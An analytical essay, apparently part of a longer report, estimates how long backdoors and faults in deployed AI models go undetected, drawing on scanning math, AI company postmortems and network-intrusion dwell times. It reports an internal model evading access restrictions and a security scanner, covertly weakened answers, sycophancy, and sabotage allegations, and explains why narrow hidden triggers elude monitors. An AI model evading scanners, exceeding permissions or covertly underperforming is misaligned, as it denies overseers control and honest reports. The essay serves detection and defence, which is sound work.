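Live monitoring can catch some of what the scanner misses. If the example service scans the model every 30 days and also runs its usual monitor, and reviewers recognise every true flag, the mean detection delay falls from 20 days to about 12, even if the scanner always misses a fifth of backdoors.

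An operator who holds the weights can use a checksum instead of scanning on a fixed schedule. This short number, calculated from a file, will almost certainly change if anyone alters the weights. Comparing it with a trusted value every hour would reveal tampering after half an hour on average and take very little compute. The operator then needs a full scan only for each new model or authorised update, ideally before users can reach it. The checksum has to cover the weights the server is using, because checking the stored file would miss a change made in the server's memory.

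### How much a positive scan proves

Backdoored models are probably rare, so most positive scans may be false. Suppose one model in 10,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner detects 80% of backdoored models but also flags 1% of clean ones. Among 10,000 models, it will flag about 100 clean ones and, on average, 0.8 backdoored ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged models will have a backdoor.

The table shows how much a result should change the estimate for different starting points.

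| Chance of a backdoor before the scan | After a positive scan | After a negative scan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8% | 1 in 49,500 |
| 1 in 100 | 45% | 1 in 490 |
| 1 in 10 | 90% | 1 in 46 |

A positive result is therefore weak evidence that a model picked at random from a public library has a backdoor, but strong evidence if the model already looked suspicious, for example because its checksum had changed without explanation.

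Half of the positive scans in the first row would be true positives if the false-positive rate were about 1 in 12,500. By the rule of three, confirming a rate that low would require testing about 37,500 clean models without a false positive, whereas Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 13.

A positive scan is often easier to check than a monitor's flag, because it may come with a phrase to try. In one of the 13 clean models, the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made the answers so similar that the scan nearly flagged the model by mistake. An engineer who tried that phrase could quickly see whether it triggered anything harmful. If each check took an hour, checking the positives from 10,000 models would take about 100 hours, or 126 hours for each real backdoor found. That is not much less than the example monitor's 167 hours per true case, but a provider that finds a backdoor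 by scanning can protect every customer who uses the model.

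## How long faults in deployed AI systems went unnoticed

Waiting times and scanning delays are calculated on the assumption that someone is running a suitable monitor or scan. Some AI companies have published dated accounts, called postmortems, of faults that reached customers. In most of these cases, users complained before the company's own tests detected anything.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the origin of an odd verbal habit. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) covers three faults in the servers that run its Claude models, and its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers three changes made to its programming agent in 2026. The start time of the fault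 in Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, comes from an xAI statement reported by Gizmodo.

| Fault | Start | Share affected | First sign | Public confirmation | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flatters users | 24 April 2025 | All GPT-4o traffic in ChatGPT from 25 April | User feedback and internal signals, by 27 April | Week of 28 April | Prompt change 27 April, rollback 28–29 April |
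| Altered prompt in Grok | 14 May 2025, about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time | Not published | Public replies on X, 14 May | 15 May | Replies stopped within a few hours |
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, 16% in the worst hour | User complaints, early August | 9 September | 4 September, last platform 18 September |
| Stray characters in Claude's answers | 25 August 2025 | Not published | User complaints | 17 September | 2 September |
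| Claude loses its most likely token | 25–26 August 2025 | Not published | User complaints | 9 September | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) |
| ChatGPT mentions goblins | November 2025 or earlier | 2.5% of responses had 66.7% of mentions | Users and a safety researcher, November | 29 April 2026 | Partly, mid-March 2026 |
| Claude Code reasons less by default | 4 March 2026 | Users who kept the default | User complaints, soon after | 23 April | 7 April |
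| Claude Code forgets its reasoning | 26 March 2026 | Sessions left idle for over an hour | User complaints | 23 April | 10 April |
| Claude Code writes too briefly | 16 April 2026 | Sessions with three models | Wider tests during the investigation | 23 April | 20 April |

### Noticing a fault and repairing it

OpenAI took three days to notice that its GPT-4o update was too flattering, and about five to remove it. The release began on a Thursday and finished the next day. Staff watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend and recognized the problem by Sunday. That night they changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the earlier model, which took about 24 hours.

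Anthropic took much longer to deal with the routing fault, which sent some requests to the wrong servers. According to Anthropic, users began complaining in early August, but at first it could not distinguish these complaints from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, about three weeks after the fault began. It began deploying a fix on day 30 and reached the last platform on day 44.

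Anthropic also declared one repair complete too early. On 9 September, its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), listed two faults as resolved. Three days later, engineers found that one of them, the token-selection fault, also affected an older model, Opus 3, and reversed the change there too.

Detection accounts for very little of the 34 days for the first Claude Code change. Anthropic had lowered the agent's default reasoning effort from high to medium because some users were waiting so long for answers that the program seemed frozen. It announced the change inside the product, and users soon complained that the agent seemed less intelligent. Anthropic then made the setting easier to find, but most users kept the default, and the company eventually changed it back to high. Faster detection would not have helped much, because Anthropic already knew about the change and the complaints.

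### An hour in theory, a month in practice

The routing fault is the easiest to compare with theory, because Anthropic published the share of requests affected. From 5 August, 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for inputs of up to a million tokens, and the answers were worse.

Suppose the same fault hit the example service, and the monitor recognised half of the degraded answers. The flag rate would rise from 0.0010 to 0.0050, and each reading would give about 0.0041 nats of evidence. The simple CUSUM formula requires 17.4 nats for a rate of one false alarm a year, so detection would take about 4,300 readings, or just over an hour. Users would receive about 340 degraded answers in that time. Without an alarm, they would receive 8,000 a day, or about 190,000 by 29 August.

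On that date, Anthropic made a routine change to its load balancing, which spreads requests over the available servers. The change accidentally sent many more requests to the wrong servers, including 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. The example monitor would detect a fault of that size in less than a minute.

The one-hour figure depends on a monitor that can recognise the fault, which Anthropic didn't have. Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake, so many misrouted answers probably looked normal. If the example monitor flagged only 1.5% of the degraded answers, it would need about 29 days to detect the fault at its original size, which is close to how long the real fault lasted.

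Ordinary test questions would not have detected the misrouting any better. Suppose Sonnet 4 answered 80% of test questions correctly on the right servers and 60% on the wrong ones. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, its average score would fall by only 0.16 percentage points, and a tester would need about 375,000 answers to collect 3 nats of evidence. With 16% misrouted, the score would fall by 3.2 points, and about 1,000 answers would be enough. These estimates hold only if test questions are routed the same way as users' requests. Anthropic did not run its regular evaluations continuously on the production system, but it promised to start doing so.

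The routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a conversation had reached the wrong server, its later messages usually went there too. A tester who sent a thousand questions in one session would probably learn about only one group of servers. To have a 95% chance of reaching the faulty group, the tester would need about 370 separate sessions. Stickiness also explains why users' reports conflicted, since some people had one bad answer after another while others saw nothing unusual. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the fault had at least one message misrouted.

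### What complaints can detect

User complaints monitor all traffic, but with very low recall. Suppose users complain about 1 in 1,000 normal answers and 1 in 100 degraded ones. A fault in 0.8% of requests would then raise complaints by about 7%. With a million requests a day and a constant normal complaint rate, a CUSUM would detect that rise in about eight days. Real complaint rates change with product launches, holidays and news stories, so a company could easily dismiss a 7% increase. A fault in 16% of requests would multiply complaints by 2.4, which is much harder to miss.

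Scattered complaints in early August 2025 did not lead Anthropic to a fault. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, when a load-balancing change took effect. Anthropic did not immediately connect the two, because the change looked routine and staff had no good way to match complaints with recent changes. Two other faults had started within the previous four days, each with different symptoms on different models.

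Overlapping faults are also a problem for alarm rules. If the first fault has already set off an alarm, a second fault may add nothing that an operator would notice before recording a new baseline.

Anthropic's privacy rules slowed its investigation. They restrict when engineers may read users' conversations, particularly those not submitted as feedback. A company with similar rules might not let reviewers read every flagged response, as reviewers at the example service are assumed to do. It could ask users for permission, or have an automated monitor read the text and show engineers only counts, but the engineers would still need some examples to reproduce the fault.

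The other two faults of August 2025 might have been easier to catch before release. One made Claude insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code. A simple filter can count unexpected characters in every answer with very little computation, but nobody had thought to look for this symptom beforehand, and Anthropic added tests for it after the eight-day fault.

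The token-selection fault came from a shortcut for finding the most likely next tokens. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, but an older workaround hid the problem until engineers removed the workaround. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who was surprised by the apparent lack of unit tests (automatic checks on small pieces of code). Such a test might have caught the fault before it reached anyone, but a single test might well have passed, because the shortcut failed only with certain settings and numbers of simultaneous requests, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

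### Tests that never met the condition

Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations in September 2025. The following spring, users were again the first to notice that Claude Code had gotten worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes the decline to three changes in the product around the model, whose weights had not changed.

The second of those changes resembled a backdoor in that it acted only under a particular condition. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the model has a record of why it took each step. Engineers wanted to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour away, to make the session cheaper to resume. Because of a bug, the program kept deleting it at every turn for the rest of the session. The agent became forgetful and repetitive, and made odd choices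 of tools.

The change that caused the fault passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's staff. The fault appeared only after an hour's pause, so a test without one could not reveal it, however many times it was repeated. Two unrelated experiments also hid the fault from staff, and one of them suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and users had the fault for 15 days.

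Anthropic later gave the faulty code to two of its models to review. With access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the mistake and Opus 4.6 did not. One known bug is only weak evidence about how often the newer model would catch others.

The third change was a system prompt instruction limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. They reversed the change four days after release.

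If a drop of that size meant that accuracy fell from 80% to 77%, collecting 3 nats of evidence would take about 1,100 independent questions, so a test with 200 questions would often miss it. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations for every prompt change and to release risky changes gradually. A gradual release makes detection easier because the operator can compare users of the new and old versions on the same day.

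OpenAI missed the sycophancy in its GPT-4o update because its release process had no test for it and its usual measures of quality looked good. By contrast, it had plenty of data, since the update reached everyone who used the model. If even one answer in a hundred had been recognisably worse, the example monitor would have needed only about 44 minutes to detect the change.

Some of those measures may even have rewarded the flattery. Before release, OpenAI tried the new version on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT in training, and these can favour agreeable answers. An alarm based on falling user satisfaction would not detect flattery that users enjoy, because each thumbs-up would count as evidence that the model was working well.

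Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company released it anyway because the ratings and test results were good, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since said that it will block a release over such doubts even when the numbers look good.

### Changes that outsiders or staff could see at once

Grok answers questions publicly on the social network X, so thousands of people can see a fault in it. On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, the replies stopped within a few hours and many were deleted, but xAI did not explain them until late the next day.

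xAI said that an unauthorised change to the system prompt had told Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the company as saying that someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had blamed a similar change for an incident in February. The company has since put Grok's system prompts on the website GitHub, where anyone can read them.

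Monitoring can detect this kind of tampering before it produces a bad answer. xAI could check every minute whether the checksum of the prompt in use matches that of the last approved version, which would reveal an unauthorised change after 30 seconds on average. Publishing the approved prompt helps outsiders only if they can also confirm that Grok is using it.

A prompt checksum might not have caught Grok's next major fault. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the problem peaked on 8 July and that xAI apologised late that Friday. The company blamed outdated code in an update, which it said had made Grok too easily influenced by users' existing posts, including extremist ones. Grok's harmful answers therefore depended partly on the posts in its input.

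OpenAI has also caught faults before outside customers could use a model. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes pausing an internal model that can work on its own for very long periods. During limited, monitored use by staff, the model got around restrictions on its access to outside systems and published results on GitHub, although it had instructions to post them only on Slack, a workplace messaging service. It also split a password-like token in two to get it past a security scanner. OpenAI restored limited access several weeks before the post was published. The post does not say when staff first noticed the behaviour or paused the model, so the delay cannot be calculated from it.

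### The goblins in ChatGPT

ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins is a harmless example of behaviour that depends on a condition. OpenAI first saw it clearly in November 2025, after releasing GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overly familiar with them, so staff began checking its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few responses asked them to include those words. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the release, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%.

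OpenAI did not consider this alarming at the time. After the release of GPT-5.4, staff and users noticed many more mentions of these creatures, and a second investigation found them concentrated in responses from Nerdy, a personality users could choose for ChatGPT. Nerdy's instructions told ChatGPT to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions.

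The other 97.5% of responses contained the remaining 33.3% of mentions. A Nerdy response therefore had about 78 times as many mentions on average as any other response:

(66.7/2.5) / (33.3/97.5) ≈ 78

Sorting mentions by personality would have revealed this quickly. If the setting made no difference, only 2.5% of mentions should come from Nerdy. If the true share is 66.7%, each mention gives about 1.8 nats of evidence on average, so ten mentions are enough to reach 17.4 nats. An operator who did not know which word or setting to suspect could test 100,000 combinations of the two, and would then need 11.5 more nats, or about six more mentions. These estimates assume that mentions are independent and that the share was already as high in November as when OpenAI measured it. Even if the share was much lower, ChatGPT has so many users that a lack of data can hardly explain the delay of several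 months.

OpenAI then looked for the cause in the model's training, using its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers to the same task with and without the creature words. A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets examined, so training had accidentally taught the model the habit.

The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI had applied the reward only with that prompt, but during training goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without it. Some of the model's answers became training examples for later models, which reinforced the habit. A well-made backdoor would not spread like this. One-third of goblin mentions occurred outside the Nerdy setting, which made the habit much easier to notice.

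OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, about four months after first measuring its models' habit of mentioning goblins. It also removed the reward that encouraged the habit and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy setting. Staff noticed this as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, and they added an instruction to suppress the habit. Turning off the setting that revealed a fault learned in training may therefore not be enough to fix it.

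### Faults missing from the record

Companies can only publish faults that someone has noticed. Suppose half of all faults are noticed within a month and the other half never are. Every published case would then have a delay of less than a month, and the average would look reassuring. Faults that many users can see, or that spoil a popular product, are also more likely to be published. Companies don't have to explain even the changes that outsiders find, as Chauvin and colleagues learned when they asked providers about suspected changes.

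None of the faults in the table was a planted backdoor, so they don't show how long one would take to detect. Where Anthropic and OpenAI published a figure, the faults affected between 0.8% and 100% of some stream of traffic, far more than the one request in a million that the example backdoor affects. Matsuoka's review found no public case of a dormant implant leading to coordinated destruction, but smaller attacks could have gone unnoticed or unreported.

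In the closest published case to a hidden behaviour with a trigger, the developer added the behaviour deliberately. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, the model gave weaker answers to requests about building frontier language models, without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Outsiders learned of it within hours from a paragraph in the system card, a 319-page document on the model's safety, rather than by examining the model's answers.

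The limits might have lasted much longer if Anthropic had not disclosed them. A monitor like the example service's that recognised half of the weakened answers would need about 16 days to detect a fault in 0.03% of all requests. The system card, quoted in Willison (2026), estimated that fewer than 0.1% of organisations would be affected. If those organisations each sent an average amount of traffic, at least 30% of their requests would have received weaker answers, and one of them could have detected the fault with the same monitor after about 28 readings. Recognising the weakened answers would be the difficult part in practice, because the model was new and users had no earlier answers for comparison. They could easily have concluded that the model was bad at this kind of work.

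Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible. It explained in a statement quoted by Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because users can probe it for weaknesses. A hidden one can be narrower and block fewer harmless requests. A narrow, hidden condition would also appeal to an attacker because it gives testers very little to find.

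The episode has made later suspicions harder to dismiss. On 24 November 2026, the developer Pietro Schirano claimed that Claude sabotages research work. Three days later, a developer known as Astropulse published results from two image models, one built with Claude and trained for 24,000 steps, the other built with Google's Gemini Neon and trained for 4,000. Astropulse then had Gemini review other projects and reported that the code ran 1.6 times faster after Claude's changes were removed. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026) describes complaints about several kinds of work, including AI research. According to MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026), Anthropic denies training Claude to sabotage work and says that the hidden limits in June lasted two days.

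The published evidence does not settle the matter. Slow code is common, and a model asked to look for sabotage may find suspicious changes in anyone's work. A fair test would be to give Claude and other models the same programming tasks many times, describing some as AI research and others as ordinary software, and have reviewers grade the code without knowing which model wrote it or how the task was described. If only Claude's code got worse, and only when the task was described as AI research, that would be good evidence of a hidden condition. The cause could still be an accident of training, as with the goblins.

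## What dwell times in network breaches can and cannot tell us

None of the published faults in AI products was a planted backdoor, so the best evidence on how long people can hide something on purpose comes from break-ins to company networks. Security firms have investigated these for many years and publish the dwell time, the number of days an intruder is in a network before anyone discovers the intrusion.

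### How investigators measure it

The longest series of dwell times comes from Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that investigates break-ins for the victims. Its *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025, and its yearly medians go back to 2011. This is probably the largest body of data on how long deliberate concealment lasts.

Investigators measure dwell time by counting the days from the earliest trace of the intruder they can find to discovery. The starting date is often uncertain. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025 Report* (2025), investigators could not determine how the intruder got in for 34% of intrusions in 2024. If the earliest traces have disappeared, the recorded dwell time is too short.

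Dwell time also includes any dormant period, which the detection delay leaves out. If an attacker alters a model's weights on 1 March, the trigger first arrives on 1 May, and the alarm fires on 10 May, the dwell time is 70 days and the detection delay is nine.

### Fourteen days or four months

Mandiant's median dwell time was 14 days in 2025, up from 11 in 2024. The table shows selected years. Data for the last column are available only from 2018, and the split by who discovered the intrusion is available only from 2015.

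| Year | Median, all cases | Median, victim found it | Median, victim learned from outside | Cases longer than six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 days | – | – | – |
| 2015 | 146 days | 56 days | 320 days | – |
| 2018 | 78 days | 50.5 days | 184 days | 32% |
| 2021 | 21 days | 18 days | 28 days | 19% |
| 2023 | 10 days | 9 days | 13 days | 12% |
| 2024 | 11 days | 10 days | 11 days | 13% |
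| 2025 | 14 days | 9 days | 25 days | 12% |

The long fall in median dwell time is too large to be an artifact of counting, and it appears both in intrusions that companies found themselves and in those that outsiders reported to them. Companies found 62% of intrusions themselves in 2017, when the median was 101 days, but only 37% in 2022, when it was 16 days, so the fall did not come simply from companies finding more of them.

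The rise from 11 to 25 days in the fourth column is probably due mostly to a change in what Mandiant counted. In 2024, it counted ransom notes as outside notifications. The notes arrived after a median of five days, while notifications from police, security firms and other outside bodies took 26. Notifications from outside bodies again took 26 days in 2025, so that year's figure of 25 probably excludes ransom notes.

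In 2025, victims discovered 52% of intrusions themselves and outside bodies reported 34%. In the other 14%, the attacker told the victim. About 38% of intrusions lasted more than a month.

Intruders who needed to stay hidden took much longer to detect. The median dwell time was 122 days for espionage and also for North Korean IT workers, who use false or stolen identities to get jobs and earn money for their government. Several of these workers went undetected for more than a year. They are perhaps the closest human equivalent of a backdoored model, because the employer gives them access willingly and most of what they do is ordinary work.

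The rise in the overall median dwell time from 11 to 14 days may reflect a change in who was attacking rather than worse detection. Spying groups rose from 8% to 16% of the attackers Mandiant encountered, and ransomware cases fell from 21% to 13% of investigations. Victims who found the intruder themselves took about as long to do so as in the year before.

### A second dataset with a median of three days

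Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) covers 661 cases that another security firm handled between November 2024 and October 2025. The median dwell time was three days, less than a quarter of Mandiant's.

Both firms measure roughly the same interval, from the intruder's arrival to discovery, so most of the difference probably comes from which cases they count. Mandiant counts targeted attacks. In the Sophos data, 84% of the victims had fewer than 1,000 employees, and 69% of the cases came from customers whose networks Sophos already monitored. The median dwell time was two days for those customers and five days for companies that called Sophos in after an incident, or six if ransomware cases are excluded from the latter group.

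The choice of cases can change the measured dwell time more than any improvement in security. SecurityBrief UK reports that an earlier Sophos median dwell time fell from four days to two because the firm had started including customers it monitored.

Sophos (2025) presents the gap between the two groups as a measure of how much active monitoring helps. Monitoring very likely helps, but the comparison overstates or understates the benefit by an unknown amount, because a monitoring team records small incidents that an unmonitored company might never notice, while a company usually pays for an investigation only when something serious has happened. A fair test would compare similar companies facing similar attacks.

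Even a three-day dwell time can be too long. In the Sophos cases, data theft typically came about 79 hours after the attack began and less than two hours before detection. Google Cloud (2024) reports that Mandiant's own testers, who attack a company's network with its permission, need only five to seven days on average to reach their goals.

### Cases the median leaves out

Ransomware shortens dwell times because attackers deliberately reveal the intrusion when they encrypt the victim's files and demand money to restore them. In 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases, the victim learned of it that way. A ransom note after five days shows only that the victim's monitoring would have taken more than five days to detect the intrusion.

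This effect is small. Of the 2025 cases that didn't involve ransomware, 40.5% ended within a week, compared with 41.5% of all cases. The spread of the remaining cases suggests that excluding ransomware would raise the median only from 14 days to about 16, so ransomware can't explain most of the gap between the 14-day median and the 122 days for espionage.

Undiscovered intrusions are a bigger problem, because nobody can count them. Suppose seven intrusions begin on the same day. The victims discover five of them, after 3, 5, 10, 20 and 60 days, and the other two are still hidden. The median of the five known cases is 10 days, but the median of all seven is 20 days, because the hidden intrusions have already lasted longer than 60 days.

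With four hidden intrusions instead of two, the true median would be 60 days. With six, more than half of the intrusions would have no end date, so the true median would be unknown. The published figure would be 10 days in every case.

Recent intrusions have also had less time to be discovered. Mandiant groups its cases by the year of the investigation, which makes long intrusions look rarer than they are when attacks are increasing. Suppose half of all intrusions last 10 days and half last 400, and the number of new intrusions doubles every year. The 400-day intrusions that end today began more than a year ago, when there were fewer than half as many new intrusions as there are now, so they make up about 32% of today's discoveries.

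The same bias will affect the first statistics on backdoored models, because the technology is so new. For a model released on 1 January 2026, any detection delay recorded by 5 December could be at most 338 days. Companies also replace their models often, which may take a backdoored model out of use before anyone finds the backdoor, and such a case would never enter the statistics.

### Two backdoors in ordinary software

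In a software supply-chain attack, the attacker hides a backdoor in a product that users trust and install themselves. Such an attack is more like a backdoored model than an ordinary break-in is, because one tampered copy reaches many organisations at once.

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program for managing computer networks. By the company's account, intruders entered its systems in September 2019, and customers could download a backdoored update from 26 March 2020. Up to 18,000 did. The backdoor waited for up to two weeks after installation and checked its surroundings before contacting the attackers. They intruded further at only about 100 companies and nine US government agencies, roughly one in 165 of the organisations that installed the update.

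The security firm FireEye, which then owned Mandiant, was among the victims. Its staff noticed that someone had registered a second phone for an employee's login, and the employee said the phone wasn't theirs. They traced the breach to Orion, and FireEye published its findings on 13 December 2020, 262 days after the update became available. Thousands of organisations had the backdoor for most of that time, and many ran security software that did not detect it.

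XZ Utils is a set of free compression tools used on most Linux systems. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to it for more than two years, gained its maintainer's trust, and released a backdoored version on 24 February 2024. On some systems, the backdoor let the holder of a secret cryptographic key run commands through SSH, the standard program for logging in to a remote computer. A tester could not have triggered the backdoor by guessing the key, which was far too long.

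Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found this backdoor without the key. While measuring the speed of a database, he noticed that SSH logins were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and announced the backdoor on 29 March, 34 days after its release and before it had reached most stable versions of Linux. Nobody is known to have used it, so there is no known use from which to measure a detection delay.

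Chance played a large part in both discoveries, so neither 262 days nor 34 is a typical figure. A slightly faster backdoor in XZ Utils might have gone undetected for years. Slowness would not reveal a backdoor in a model's weights, because the model does the same number of calculations for each token whether or not the trigger is present.

### Searching old records once the trigger is known

After discovering an attack, investigators can search stored records to find out when it began and whom it affected. FireEye published the internet address that the Orion backdoor contacted, so other organisations could search their own logs for it. An organisation that kept logs for 90 days could search back only to 14 September 2020, almost six months after the update came out.

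Investigators often lack the logs that would show when an intrusion began. Mandiant reports an average dwell time of 393 days for cases involving BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that spies install on network equipment. Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days to save money, so they would have no record of the first 303 days of a 393-day intrusion. Those that keep logs for 360 days would still miss the first month. Some intruders also delete log entries or falsify the dates on files. In the Sophos cases, missing logs were the second most common weakness of their kind, partly because some firewalls keep records for only seven days by default, or only one.

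The operator of a language model is in principle in a much better position, because every request and response passes through the operator's servers. If an average exchange takes 4 kilobytes, the example service produces about 1.5 terabytes of text a year, which fits on one ordinary disk. An agent's records would be much larger.

Suppose the example monitor catches its first harmful response on day 20, after 19 others have gone out. The monitor never checked about 18 of those. If the operator ran it on all the unchecked responses, it would flag about nine of the 18, along with some 18,000 harmless responses. If the trigger was a distinctive phrase and the operator knew it, a text search would find all 19 with few or no false matches.

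The operator therefore has to work out the trigger from a single case. One way is to resend the request with half of the words removed, see whether the harmful behaviour remains, and repeat with whichever half contains the trigger. If the trigger is one word in a 200-word request, this takes about eight rounds, though each round may need several attempts because the model's answers vary. The search fails if the trigger combines words from both halves. A trigger based on meaning, or one that builds up over a long conversation, may have no specific phrase to find.

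The records also have to go back far enough. With one triggered request a day, the first true flag has a 99% chance of coming within 90 days, so 90 days of records would nearly always cover every earlier use. If the trigger were ten times rarer, the first true flag would come after day 90 in about 64% of cases, and the records of the earliest uses would be gone.

Privacy may be a greater obstacle than storage. Some business customers have contracts that forbid the provider from keeping their conversations, and these may be the customers an attacker would choose. A provider could still store the flagged responses, or let the customer keep the full record and search it on request.

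### Whether a backdoored model is easier to find than an intruder

A network intruder can choose to hide on machines that lack security software. Spies who use BRICKSTORM favour network equipment that can't run ordinary security software, and Sophos found unprotected computers in 29% of its cases. A model can't hide from its operator in this way, because its output has to pass through the operator's servers to have any effect. A chatbot also can't delete the operator's records of what it wrote, but an agent with broad access to the operator's systems might be able to, so the operator should store the logs where the agent can't reach them.

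A backdoor in a model's weights also stays the same during an investigation, whereas a network intruder who realises that investigators are close can switch tools or stop all activity for a month. The attacker can stop sending the trigger, but the backdoor will still respond to it in the same way.

Most intruders have to keep working to get what they want, and each step can give them away. In the Sophos cases, they took a median of 3.4 hours to go after Active Directory, the system that controls accounts and passwords on many company networks. A backdoor in an AI model, by contrast, does nothing between triggers and needs neither stolen passwords nor a connection to the attacker.

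Outsiders are also less likely to warn the operator of a backdoored model. Police and security firms often learn of a break-in when they find stolen data or gain access to a server that the attacker used against many victims. A backdoor that only inserts flaws into code uses no such server. The nearest equivalent to their warnings would come from a researcher who finds the backdoor in a public copy of the model and alerts everyone else who uses it.

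The example monitor's median wait for a true flag is 14 days, which matches Mandiant's median for 2025 only by coincidence. If the trigger arrived every nine days instead of every day, the median would be about four months, close to the figure for spies and North Korean workers. Dwell times don't measure how often an attacker would use a model's trigger, so an operator cannot use them to tell which case applies.
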